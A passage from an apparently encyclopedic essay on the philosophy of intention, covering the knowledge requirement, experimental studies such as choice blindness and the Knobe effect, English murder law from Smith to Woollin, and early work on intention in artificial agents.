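A defender of the requirement has to deny this last point, which is hard. If a neighbour asked why she was filling the tank at that hour, she would say that the taps had run dry. She might add that she hoped she *was* filling it, but she would not reject the question.

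### The patient's fist

One weaker requirement is that a person acting intentionally must believe that she is doing something as a means to what she is doing. The copier meets this requirement, because he believes that he is pressing hard. In 2008 Kieran Setiya described a patient who does not. Movement is slowly returning to the patient's paralysed hand, and he is not sure whether he can clench his fist yet. He tries behind his back, with the hand numbed by an anaesthetic, and the fist closes. He seems to have clenched it intentionally, but at the time he did not believe that he was clenching it, and he was not doing anything else in order to clench it.

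Setiya responds that belief comes in degrees. A person who forms an intention becomes more confident than she would otherwise be that she is doing the thing or will do it. The patient might go from thinking it very unlikely that his fist is closed to thinking the chances are about even.

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, want to keep the claim that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. They discuss a similar patient, whose doctor tells him that a paralysing drug will wear off at noon. The doctor has read the wrong chart but happens to be right. They reply that when the patient clenches his fist at noon, he can feel it closing and so knows that he is clenching it. If the drug has also removed the feeling, they find it less clear that he acts intentionally. But he set out to clench his fist and did so, and it is hard to see why numbness should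 make that less intentional.

A nurse standing behind Setiya's patient can see that his fist has closed, while he only half believes it. Setiya's principle may be true, but it doesn't make the patient as reliable as the nurse about what his hand is doing. He is still the better judge of whether he was trying to clench it or had a spasm.

### A licence for wishful thinking

Some philosophers think that intending to do something partly consists in believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed in 1971 that it is odd to say, "I intend to swim tonight, but I might not." People also normally express the intention by saying, "I'm going to swim tonight," which sounds like a statement of belief. The theory might also explain Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence. A woman who believes that she will visit the zoo, and that nobody gets in without booking, ought to believe that she will book.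 Bratman objects that she could meet this demand by merely *believing* that she will book, whereas his requirement is that she intend to book.

Grice had a more basic objection. Suppose a woman can't decide at lunch whether to swim after work, and has no more evidence that she will than that she won't. She then decides to swim, and on this theory she now believes that she will. Yet she has learned nothing new about the pool, her health or her habits. She seems to believe it because she wants it to be so. Grice said this would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking", and he thought such thinking was never permissible.

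He proposed instead that people *infer* what they are doing and will do. The swimmer knows that she has decided to swim, that she can swim, and that she usually does what she decides to do, so she concludes that she will swim. Paul defended a view of this kind in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009). The view easily accounts for the copier, who knows what he has decided but has poor evidence about the tenth sheet. It also gives agents a modest authority, because a person normally learns of her own decision before anyone else does. But once the swimmer has told her coach what she has decided, he can draw the same conclusion from the same premises, and he may draw a better one if he has watched her skip training every Thursday for a year.

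In *Alienation or Regress* (2020), Piñeros Glasscock argues that this view either leaves people alienated from their actions or leads to a vicious regress. Anscombe's bell-ringer, who exclaims that he did not know he was ringing the bell, illustrates the alienation. He infers that he is ringing it, and his knowledge is the same in kind as that of someone across the room. A swimmer in the middle of a length does not seem to be in his position, but she may be inferring what she is doing without realizing it, since people make many inferences without noticing.

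Velleman answers Grice by denying that evidence has to come before belief. In his early work he described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. People want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. The swimmer's belief that she will swim therefore helps make her swim, and if she knows this, she has good evidence for the belief as soon as she has it. Bratman objected that, by the same reasoning, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel drawn to trip over it.

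Critics also compare Velleman's intentions with faith. A walker comes to a wide chasm and has no evidence that she can jump it, but she knows that believing she can would make her succeed. Velleman's rule permits her to believe it, though most of us would think her reckless, and it is doubtful that she could bring herself to do so.

Setiya's answer handles the chasm case better. He accepts that beliefs generally need prior evidence but makes an exception for people who know how to do what they intend. The swimmer knows how to swim, so if her belief comes true, it is to her credit and no accident. The walker has no such know-how. But Setiya's exception cannot cover everything the swimmer believes. She still needs evidence to know whether the pool is open. Anscombe had conceded something similar about the woman painting her wall, who had to read the label on the tin.

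### Mopping with dirty water

Piñeros Glasscock argues against the knowledge requirement by adapting an argument about feeling cold that Timothy Williamson published in 2000, rather than relying on unusual cases like the carbon copier. In Williamson's example, a woman warms up so gradually on a chilly morning that she cannot tell one moment's feeling from the next. Just before she stops feeling cold, she may still correctly believe that she feels cold. Williamson denies that she knows it, because she could so easily have been wrong.

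In Piñeros Glasscock's story, Hades gives Sisyphus a mop and orders him to clean the floors of the Underworld with river water. The water is clear at noon but gets steadily dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus mops all day, paying close attention, and gradually loses confidence that he is cleaning anything. Beddor and Pavese set out a version of the argument based on this case.

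1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. Anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it intentionally.
3. If Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he is still intentionally cleaning them at the next.
4. So he is intentionally cleaning the floors a moment after noon.
5. By repeating these steps, we can show that he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.
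6. But at midnight he is not cleaning the floors at all, because he is making them dirtier.

Piñeros Glasscock makes each moment a millisecond, so the repetition could take some 43 million steps. Since the conclusion is absurd, we have to reject one of the premises, and he rejects the second, the knowledge requirement. The third is Williamson's principle that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone walking past a row of real lemons followed by wax ones might point to the last real one and call it a lemon. She would be right, but she wouldn't know it was a lemon, because she would have said the same of the wax one next to it.

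A follower of Thompson might reply that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight, only unsuccessfully. Piñeros Glasscock answers that nobody can be crossing a road in a desert with no road for miles, whatever she intends. Another reply is that Sisyphus's intention helps to determine what he is doing, so he cannot be wrong about his cleaning in the way he could be about a lemon. Piñeros Glasscock responds with Anscombe's building director. Suppose the director is giving orders today to an electrician who carries them out perfectly, while everyone else on the site ignores the director. His belief that the wiring is going in is correct only because he happens to be giving orders to the one person who obeys. Even if his orders may determine what the electrician does, he can't learn from them how reliable his workforce is.

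The argument also threatens weaker requirements, such as knowing that one is trying. A tired patient agrees to keep moving her finger for as long as she can, and slowly falls asleep. At some point she stops trying to move it and only idly thinks about moving it, but she can't tell exactly when. So there may be a moment when she is trying without knowing it, which counts against those who said that the copier at least knows he is trying. Piñeros Glasscock still thinks there is an important link between acting intentionally and knowing what one is doing. He suggests, without working the idea out, that the function of the will might be to give us knowledge of our actions, as the function of sight is to give us knowledge of our surroundings. The will could then sometimes fail to give us that knowledge, just as sight can fail.

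Beddor and Pavese accept that the second premise is false but replace it with the weaker premise that a person who is doing something intentionally must know that she is *doing* it, though she need not know that she is doing it *intentionally*. It follows that at noon Sisyphus knows he is cleaning the floors, and so that he is still cleaning them a moment later. But it doesn't follow that he is still doing it intentionally, so the argument stops there.

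Beddor and Pavese want to keep some knowledge requirement because it explains why lucky successes aren't intentional. In an example from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, a man called Fred can stop a nuclear reactor from exploding only by typing a ten-digit code he doesn't know. He types the first ten digits that come to mind, and they are correct. He did not type the correct code intentionally, and Beddor and Pavese's explanation is that he neither knew he was typing it nor knew how to. They object that Piñeros Glasscock's comparison with sight doesn't cover people like Fred, in whom the will isn't working properly.

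But their weaker requirement is hard to combine with Anscombe's view that some things, such as greeting someone, can only be done intentionally. Suppose Diogenes has to greet the souls who arrive in the Underworld, one a minute, from nine in the morning. His greetings become feebler all day, and at midnight he doesn't greet the last soul at all. If every greeting is intentional, then whenever he greets someone he knows that he is greeting them, and the small steps again lead to an absurd conclusion.

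Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that any action is intentional by its nature. In their example, a mischievous taxi driver tells a visitor called Glen that the local custom is to wave with the left hand, though a left-handed wave is an insult there. Glen confuses his left with his right, waves to an acquaintance with his right hand by mistake, and gets a friendly wave back. Beddor and Pavese hold that Glen has greeted his acquaintance, but not intentionally.

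Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis would rather give up the knowledge requirement. They argue that even if people can greet someone by accident, nobody can unintentionally do something intentionally. They also think that lying, in the literal sense, is always intentional. They imagine a person who apologizes for having had no idea that she was walking intentionally, since she had only meant to be walking. Her apology makes no sense, but in explaining why, they assume that nobody can be doing something intentionally if she has *no idea* that she is doing it. So they reject the knowledge requirement but keep a weaker one, which their woman at the dark pump satisfies.

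On either view, the authority claim is only slightly weakened. Sisyphus knows what he is doing at noon, and near the turning point Hades could not detect the change from one moment to the next either. With an instrument for measuring dirt, Hades could tell better than Sisyphus when the mopping stopped cleaning the floors, but he would still need to find out whether Sisyphus kept mopping in order to clean them or in order to defy him. Hadisi's *Autonomy as Practical Understanding* treats intentional action itself as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the agent has practical knowledge, so there need be no exact moment at which Sisyphus stops cleaning intentionally.

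### What people say about lucky shots and locked doors

Anscombe thought she was describing a distinction that people already draw when they ask one another "Why?", so it would matter to her if most people called actions intentional when the agents did not know what they were doing. Vekony, Mele and Rose, in *Intentional Action Without Knowledge* (2020), tested whether they do in two studies, each with 250 US adults recruited online. They avoided stories about harmful side effects, where moral disapproval may affect the answers.

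The first study used five stories about skill. In one, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws, is practising basketball alone. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound. The ball goes in, but he has no idea whether it has. Each participant read one story and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average they gave 5.06 to the statement that the agent acted intentionally, 2.38 to the statement that he knew what he was doing, and 2.20 to the statement that he was aware of it. The average for "intentionally" was clearly above the midpoint in every story except one about miniature golf.

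The second study was about habit. Suzy locks her front door every morning. One day she locks it while thinking about something else, reaches her car, and has to go back to check. Across five such stories, the average ratings were 4.88 for acting intentionally, 3.32 for knowledge and 3.05 for awareness. Many participants credited Suzy with knowledge or awareness, which surprised the researchers. Among the 133 people who denied her both, the average for acting intentionally fell to 4.38, still slightly above the midpoint.

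A defender of Anscombe can explain Andy's case more easily than Suzy's. Andy knew he was shooting at the basket for as long as he had any control over the ball, and was ignorant only of the result. Suzy, if she really was unaware of turning the key, should reject the question "Why are you locking the door?" as the man with the saw did. The defender could say that she knew it without consciously thinking about it, as we know our own telephone number while asleep. Paul describes a harder case, in which a driver on "autopilot" signals a left turn out of habit. She can find out that she is signalling only by looking at the dashboard, so it is difficult to insist that she already knew.

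Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, asked about a different kind of knowledge, knowing *how* to achieve one's aim. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has been promoted. He thinks it was Ed and writes to an email address he remembers as Ed's. In fact Susan was promoted and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person by luck. In the comparison story, Alvin is right about both the promotion and the address. Other participants read about an employee who wants to lose a lottery, a desert guide who finds water where she saw a mirage, and a spy who sends a signal at exactly four o'clock by relying on a clock that stopped at four the day before. They rated statements from −50 to 50.

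| Story | Participants | "Intentionally", ordinary success | "Intentionally", lucky success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email and two similar stories | 478 | 43 | −10 |
| Losing the lottery | 157 | 44 | 2 |
| Finding water in the desert | 159 | 28 | −11 |
| Signalling at four o'clock | 157 | 44 | 14 |
| The same signal, with a clearer question | 158 | 46 | 12 |

In every story, people were much less willing to call the action intentional when it succeeded by luck. They were also less willing to say that the agent had the relevant knowledge, and in most of the studies a statistical analysis suggested that this partly explained their judgments about intention. Pavese and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with those of Vekony and colleagues, since someone can know how to do something without knowing that she is doing it.

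The two sets of results fit together. Andy's shot goes in because he is good at shooting, whereas the guide finds water by coincidence. People seem to require that success not be a fluke, and to care less about whether the agent can tell that she is succeeding. Even knowledge of the means may not be necessary. In the stopped-clock story, participants on average denied that the spy knew it was four o'clock, but still leaned towards saying that she sent the signal at four intentionally.

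### Stockings and swapped photographs

A person may know what she is doing and be wrong about why. The cook who left soap on her knife to spoil a guest's lunch told herself that she only wanted to serve something nice. In 2019 Eric Marcus defended the knowledge requirement against such cases by arguing that people who deceive themselves know what they are doing but avoid thinking about it because it is painful. This explanation fits the cook, who needs to tell herself this only because she half remembers the soap on the knife, but it is less convincing for people who have nothing to hide.

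In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost all denied it. In related experiments, outsiders who only read about a situation guessed much the same reasons as the people in it gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices as a stranger would, by relying on common beliefs about what usually influences people.

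Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position appears only when researchers compare many shoppers, and no shopper could have noticed it in her own case. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers' answers may have been more accurate than they seem. The shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. If each followed a rule such as "prefer the latest pair unless it is worse than the best so far", she would usually choose the last pair and would be right to say that she was judging quality.

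Anscombe's distinction between reasons and causes supports this defence. If a shopper chose the pair of stockings that seemed best to her, she gives her reason when she says so. She did not know what caused that pair to seem best, but Anscombe never held that people are authorities on causes of that sort. This reply is harder for Davidson to make, because he thought that a person's reason is the one that causes her action. If the quality of the stockings played no part in causing the choice, he has to say either that the shopper is wrong about her reason or that her *belief* about their quality caused it.

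Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more troubling kind of error in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. In 2010 the group got similar results from shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea in a supermarket. They called the effect *choice blindness*.

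Nobody can have chosen a face for earrings it didn't have, so the reasons people sincerely gave here were not the ones they had acted on. But the mistakes may depend on how the experimenter asks. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, and for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. In 2017 Andrés Rieznik and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire in Argentina, and found that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't notice the change.

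These experiments count against any version of the authority claim on which people's explanations of their past choices are nearly always right, but not against the claim that people know what they are doing while they are doing it. Every participant knew that he was choosing between two faces, and presumably also which face he was pointing at. The trick misled him afterwards about a decision that mattered very little to him. The man at the pump has been going to work for years. He is less likely to forget whether he hates the people in the house, though he has a much stronger motive to deceive himself about it.

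Johansson and colleagues also reported in 2014 that when people saw the same pair of faces again, they tended to choose the one the experimenter had wrongly handed them. They may have come to prefer that face by accepting and defending a choice they had never made. This is perhaps the closest the experiments come to the declaration claim, but it concerns only the later choice, since nothing a participant said about the earrings could change which face he had chosen the first time.

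## How observers and courts decide what someone intended, 1961 to today

The researchers who swapped people's photographs could ask them why they had made their choice. But a cat crouching in the grass can't say why it is there, and a defendant in a murder trial has a strong motive to give whatever answer will get him acquitted. In both cases, other people have to infer the intention from what they can see and find out.

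### A cat stalking a bird

Anscombe explained intention through a question and people's answers to it, yet she had no doubt that animals have intentions. She explains how they can in section 47 of *Intention*. When we describe what a cat is doing, we say what *further* thing it is doing in making certain movements. For example, in creeping forward and staring at a bird, it is stalking the bird. "Stalking the bird" explains "creeping forward and staring", as "filling the cistern" explains "working the pump". If a child asks why the cat is moving like that, we answer for the cat and tell the child to look at the cat's eyes.

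An animal's action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, discusses an example from one of Anscombe's later papers, in which a bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird landed on the twig intentionally and in the lime unintentionally, though it landed only once. Anscombe thought we could say this without supposing that the bird thinks about descriptions. It wanted to land on the twig but not in the lime.

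Anscombe's readers disagree about what justifies us in saying what an animal intends. Moran and Stone emphasize that a person who states an intention sets a standard by which her later behaviour can be a mistake. They claim that a cat's movements indicate only what it actually goes on to do. Martin Gustafsson objects that we could then never see an animal make a mistake, and that its intentions would be a fiction of ours. He thinks we rely on knowing what is good for animals of its kind. Richter replies that we often only have to look, since anyone can see that a dog is trying to eat some chocolate, even though chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Richter is right about such easy cases, and mistakes can be just as easy to see. If a dog chases a squirrel across a park and then barks up a tree the squirrel has already left, we can tell from the chase that the dog is after the squirrel and is wrong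 about where it is.

Anscombe denied that a cat can *express* its intention. She criticized Wittgenstein for calling a cat's stalking the natural expression of one, and remarked that we might as well call a car's stalling the expression of its being about to stop. A woman can say that she is going out and then stay at home, or say it to deceive someone. But the cat's intention to catch a bird exists only in its stalking, so we cannot credit it with a plan to hunt next Thursday. The cat also cannot correct us when we misread it. If we cannot tell whether a cat at the door wants to go out or wants attention, the best we can do is open the door and see what it does.

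An agent can therefore have an intention without being able to tell anyone about it. Whether the cat *knows* what it is doing is a harder question for Anscombe, because she made such knowledge a mark of intentional action. She says only that the cat cannot express any such knowledge.

### What a reasonable driver would have foreseen

The Law Commission (2025), the official body that recommends legal reforms, defines murder in English law as killing someone with the intention to kill or to cause very serious injury. Juries often have to decide whether a defendant had that intention even though he denies it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn, one of the House of Lords judges, reviewed the rules that courts had given juries since the early 1960s and thought that none of the earlier decisions had settled the law satisfactorily.

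In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), a man trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this was murder because the driver had foreseen death or serious injury as likely. It added that the law would treat him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen.

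The ruling strengthened an old presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. The presumption is a sensible rule of thumb, but after *Smith* a jury had to apply it whatever the driver had been thinking. It would not have helped him if he had panicked and believed that the policeman had let go.

Parliament reversed the ruling in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under it, a jury does not have to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. The jury must decide from all the evidence, including how probable the result was, whether he did intend or foresee it. But the section does not define intention, and the courts spent the next thirty years working out what to tell juries about people who foresee a death without aiming at it.

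### From high probability to virtual certainty

In 1972 Pearl Hyam poured petrol through the letterbox of Mrs Booth, her rival in love, and set it alight. Two of Mrs Booth's children died. Hyam said that she had wanted only to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. The judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable, and they did. In 1974 the House of Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority disagreed about what she had to have foreseen. One required a high probability, another a probability, and the third only a serious risk.

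*R v Moloney* (1985) narrowed this. A soldier had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over which of them could load a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge proposed that juries could infer that the defendant intended death or serious injury if it was a natural consequence of his act and he foresaw it as one. According to *Woollin*, a legal commentary, foresight was now only evidence of intention, except when someone foresees a result as morally certain. Lord Bridge's example was a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. He intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

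Higher courts soon found Lord Bridge's new questions misleading because they did not mention probability. In the case before them, two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. The two said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger, but a jury that heard the questions convicted them of murder.

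In *R v Nedrick* (1986), another case in which the defendant started a fire through a front door, the Court of Appeal offered a stricter test. If the defendant may not have been aiming at death or serious injury, the jury may infer intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realized this.

Woollin's own case tested that rule. He had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull, and the prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The trial judge had told the jury it could find intention if Woollin must have realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords decided that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. It replaced his murder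 conviction with one for manslaughter.

| Rule | What the jury considers | What it may or must conclude | How the rule treats this |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith* (1961) | What a reasonable person would have foreseen | He must have foreseen it too | As a substitute for what he actually foresaw |
| Section 8 (1967) | All the evidence, including how probable the result was | He may have intended or foreseen it | As evidence |
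| *Hyam* (1974) | Whether she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable | She is guilty of murder | As intention itself, or as good as intention |
| *Moloney* (1985) | Whether the result was a natural consequence that he foresaw | He may have intended it | As evidence, unless he foresaw it as morally certain |
| *Nedrick* (1986) | Whether the result was virtually certain and he realized this | The jury may "infer" intention | As evidence, going by its wording |
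| *Woollin* (1998) | The same | The jury may "find" intention | Unclear |

The judges made the change from "infer" to "find" in the last row for clarity, but it also bears on what a jury is doing. A jury that infers intention from foresight treats foresight as evidence of something else, such as an aim. The prosecution in *Woollin* had conceded that the father did not want to injure his son, so it is hard to see what else his foresight could have been evidence of. Lord Steyn accordingly wrote that, under the rule, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

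The rule is hard to reconcile with this statement. Under the rule, jurors may not find intention *unless* both conditions hold, so they are free not to find it even when both do. That freedom makes no sense if foreseeing a virtual certainty is the same as intending it.

The Court of Appeal returned to the question in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), in which a group of young men threw a student off a bridge into a river after he told them that he could not swim. The court held that a jury *may* find intention from foresight of virtual certainty, and that the trial judge had been wrong to say it must. But it upheld the convictions, remarking that in such a case a rule of evidence and a rule of law differed very little.

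That is still roughly the position. In June 2026 the Law Commission proposed dividing murder in two. Killing with the intention to kill would be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence, and killing with the intention to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder. The consultation closed on 30 September. The barrister Allison Summers (2026) reports that final recommendations are not expected until 2028, and the government need not accept them. If Parliament adopted the scheme, a life sentence could depend on whether someone like Hyam intended her victims to die or only to be hurt.

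### Would the plan have failed?

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), offers a simple test for separating what people intend from what they merely foresee. On this test, an agent intended an effect if they would have considered the action a failure without it.

On 13 December 1867 Irish nationalists exploded a bomb against the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London, hoping to free their comrades. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and no prisoner escaped. A court convicted Michael Barrett of murder on the ground that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill, and the authorities hanged him in May 1868. By Duff's test, Barrett did not intend the deaths, because the plan would have succeeded completely if the bomb had killed nobody and the prisoners had got out.

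The test also gives a different answer from Lord Bridge's about the plane. Suppose the passenger is on the run and takes the first flight out of London, which is bound for Manchester. If it lands at Luton instead, nothing has gone wrong from his point of view, so he did not intend to go to Manchester. He did intend to go there if he chose the flight because Manchester was a good place to hide.

Duff does not conclude that Barrett was innocent of murder. Like Bratman, he separates what people intend from what they bring about *intentionally*. He holds that people bring about an effect intentionally if they expect it and it gives them a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, but it would be odd to say he marked the snow intentionally unless there was a reason to leave it untouched. The deaths of twelve people are an overwhelming reason not to explode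 a bomb. If Barrett was certain that people would die, he killed them intentionally, though he did not intend to kill them.

This distinction helps with the puzzle about *Woollin*. The virtual-certainty rule is a poor test of what someone was aiming at, but a fairly good test of whether he killed intentionally in Duff's sense. The judges seem to have wanted one word to cover both. Anscombe would have resisted this solution in 1957, because under Duff's definition her man at the pump poisons people intentionally.

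In the chapter *Intention in Action*, Duff considers a difficult case for his test, in which a man returns a lost wallet to get a reward. If the man would have returned it anyway, his action might not be a failure without the reward, even though he was after it. Duff answers that the man's full aim was to get the reward *or* to return someone's property. The reply *Paradigm intention* (1992) argues that Duff's conditions for intended action need extensive modification. The test also faces the problem of closeness raised by the case of the trapped caver.

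### Seeing a punch

Duff's test depends on what the agent would count as failure, which may seem impossible for anyone else to know. Duff thinks judges misunderstand observation when they say, as they often have, that a jury cannot look into a defendant's mind and must infer his intention from outward signs.

Suppose Ian punches Pat in the face during an argument in a pub, and a witness tells the police that she saw Ian hit Pat. Her knowledge starts with Ian hitting Pat, and his intention is part of what she sees. Duff attacks the view that she strictly saw only an arm move and touch a face, and then inferred an intention she could not see. She would find it very hard to describe the bare movements, and even if she managed it, nobody could work out from her description what Ian was up to.

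The witness might be wrong. Perhaps they were discussing a boxing match, and Ian misjudged the distance while demonstrating a famous left hook. But she would correct her mistake by learning more about the conversation, without having to look inside his head. Duff compares this to making sense of a puzzling page in a book by reading the pages around it. To find out what Hyam wanted, we would consider her relations with Mrs Booth, her precautions against being caught, her failure to call the fire brigade, and what she would have done if she had found that Mrs Booth had already moved away.

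Duff also argues that intentions and actions cannot be wholly separate. We can imagine one person who never manages to do what she intends, but not a world in which nobody ever does, because a state of mind with so little connection to behaviour would not be intention.

This counts against the idea that intentions are private objects only their owner can inspect, but not against every form of the mental-state view. Bratman, for example, can agree that a state with no tendency to produce action would not be an intention, and that we see intentions in people's conduct, much as we see that someone is tired.

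Duff still gives agents a special position, because they know their own intentions by forming them and acting on them. Ian knows whether he was demonstrating a punch or throwing one because he was the person doing it.

### Is the law looking for the wrong thing?

In *Intention in Criminal Law*, Donnelly-Lazarov (2017) uses this kind of knowledge to argue that criminal law largely shares most philosophers' mistaken view that intention is a state of mind.

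Donnelly-Lazarov draws on Anscombe but goes beyond her, holding that "intention" is simply our concept for the knowledge we have of our own actions without observing them. On this account, once jurors have established what someone was knowingly doing in this sense, they have no further inner state to look for. Donnelly-Lazarov also denies that intention is tied exclusively to the agent's reasons, and so disagrees with both Duff and the courts.

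If this is right, *Woollin* concerns the wrong kind of knowledge. A man who realizes that throwing a baby on to a hard floor will injure it knows this from experience, as any bystander would. Anscombe would call that speculative knowledge. It may make him as guilty as someone who aims at the injury, but it is a different kind of knowledge from his knowledge that he is throwing the baby.

A difficulty for the proposal is that, if intention just is the agent's knowledge, the woman at the dark pump was not filling her tank intentionally, though she seemed to be. Donnelly-Lazarov accepts that courts have the authority to decide what "intention" means in law. The argument could therefore show that judges misdescribe what they ask juries to find, without showing that juries convict the wrong people.

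### The chairman who didn't care

Duff noticed in 1990 that people apply different standards to good and bad side effects. Someone who opens a factory where labour is cheap, knowing that this will help the unemployed, does not help them intentionally if he cares only about his costs. Yet we would hold him responsible for a harm he foresaw just as clearly.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this asymmetry on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read a story in which a company's vice-president tells its chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one version the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will also help the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted effect.

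Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the others said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people who read about a lieutenant whose order moved soldiers into or out of the line of fire. The figures were 77 per cent for moving them into it and 30 per cent for moving them out.

The result has held up well. In 2018 the international project Many Labs 2 repeated the chairman study with almost 8,000 people, who on average rated the harm about 5.3 out of 7 for intentionality and the help about 2.2. Researchers have also found the asymmetry in children of four and five. In 2017 Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde reported that professional judges in France showed it too, and that the worse the side effect was, the more inclined the judges were to call it intentional.

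Some psychologists and philosophers explain the asymmetry as a bias: people want to blame the chairman, so they exaggerate how intentionally he acted. Others think that people use the word "intentionally" to convey blame, because saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally would sound like an excuse. But a later story of Knobe's counts against both explanations. In Nazi Germany, a businessman who cares only about profit makes a change that he knows will violate a racist law. Most participants said that he violated the law intentionally, though they would hardly have blamed him for that. When the change instead complied with the law, few said that he fulfilled it intentionally.

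Edouard Machery proposed in 2008 that people call an effect intentional when they see it as a cost that the agent accepts for the sake of a benefit. He described a thirsty man who orders the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the man learns that it now costs a dollar more and says he doesn't care, and 95 per cent of participants said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In the other, he learns that it comes in a free commemorative cup and says the same, and 45 per cent said he got the cup intentionally. Neither version involves a moral question. However, harm to the environment is no cost to a chairman who does not care about it, so Machery has to say that participants count it as a cost to him anyway.

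Richard Holton suggested in 2010 that the asymmetry arises because someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but follows it intentionally only if it guides him. This fits the cases of the chairman and the Nazi law well, though the smoothie case less obviously. Knobe came to think that people judge an attitude by comparing it with the one they would normally expect. We expect a chairman to be at least somewhat against harming the environment, so his indifference counts as a willingness to harm it. We also expect him to be somewhat in favour of helping it, and the same indifference falls short of that expectation.

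These last two explanations seem better than a simple bias, and they are compatible with Duff's view that calling an effect intentional is partly asking someone to answer for it. In both stories, the chairman has the same plan and knows about the side effect. The stories differ in whether the effect gave him a reason to stop, which other people judge by their own standards. Later surveys suggest that far fewer people think it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment than think he harmed it intentionally. So the studies do not show that observers' disapproval can change what someone was aiming at, but they do suggest that a judge who tells jurors to give "intention" its ordinary meaning is inviting them to consider how bad the result was.

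### The tutor and the failed essay

Dario Compagno has tried to make such judgments more systematic. According to Codognato and Dozzi's summary of his method in *Anscombe and Practices* (2024), an observer begins with everything an action causes and asks whether the agent would have acted differently if they had not wanted a particular effect. If so, that effect was part of the aim. Observers can test this when the agent acts more than once or has alternatives to choose from.

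An example of Duff's suggests how far observers can test a person's account of his own intention. A tutor fails an essay by a student who has annoyed him all term. He knows the mark will hurt her and admits he is pleased about it, but says he was only giving the essay the mark it deserved. His colleagues can read the essay and check whether he failed equally weak essays by students he liked, and whether he has passed poor work by this student before. If the marks are inconsistent, his colleagues have good reason not to believe him.

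If the marks are all fair, the evidence doesn't show whether the tutor acted from spite, because a spiteful tutor would have given her weak essay the same mark. His colleagues can establish that he knew he would hurt her, which would be enough for a court that asked only about foresight. To learn whether he failed her *in order to* hurt her, they have to ask him, and his honest answer is better evidence than anything else they have.

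## Ascribing intentions to artificial agents, 1990 to today

The tutor's colleagues could at least ask him why he had failed the essay. *Language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will also answer questions about why they did something. But they learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, including countless people's explanations of what they meant to do, so they could give a convincing answer without having intended anything. We can often see what a cat intends even though it never answers us, but when a language model answers, we still have to find out whether it had an intention.

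### A robot that fetches beer

In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque imagined a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer and Willie agrees, but then decides to do something else and doesn't bring it. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed. The next time, Willie brings the beer even though the owner has called off the request.

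Cohen and Levesque wanted to specify exactly when an agent should keep an intention. On their definition, an agent has a *persistent goal* if it wants something to happen, believes that it hasn't happened yet, and will keep wanting it at least until it believes that it has happened or never will. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. The belief condition prevents an agent from carrying out its intention by accident, and it slightly resembles Anscombe's requirement that agents know what they are doing. But the idea of commitment came from Bratman. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) explains that remembering a decision is of little use to an agent that is not committed to it.

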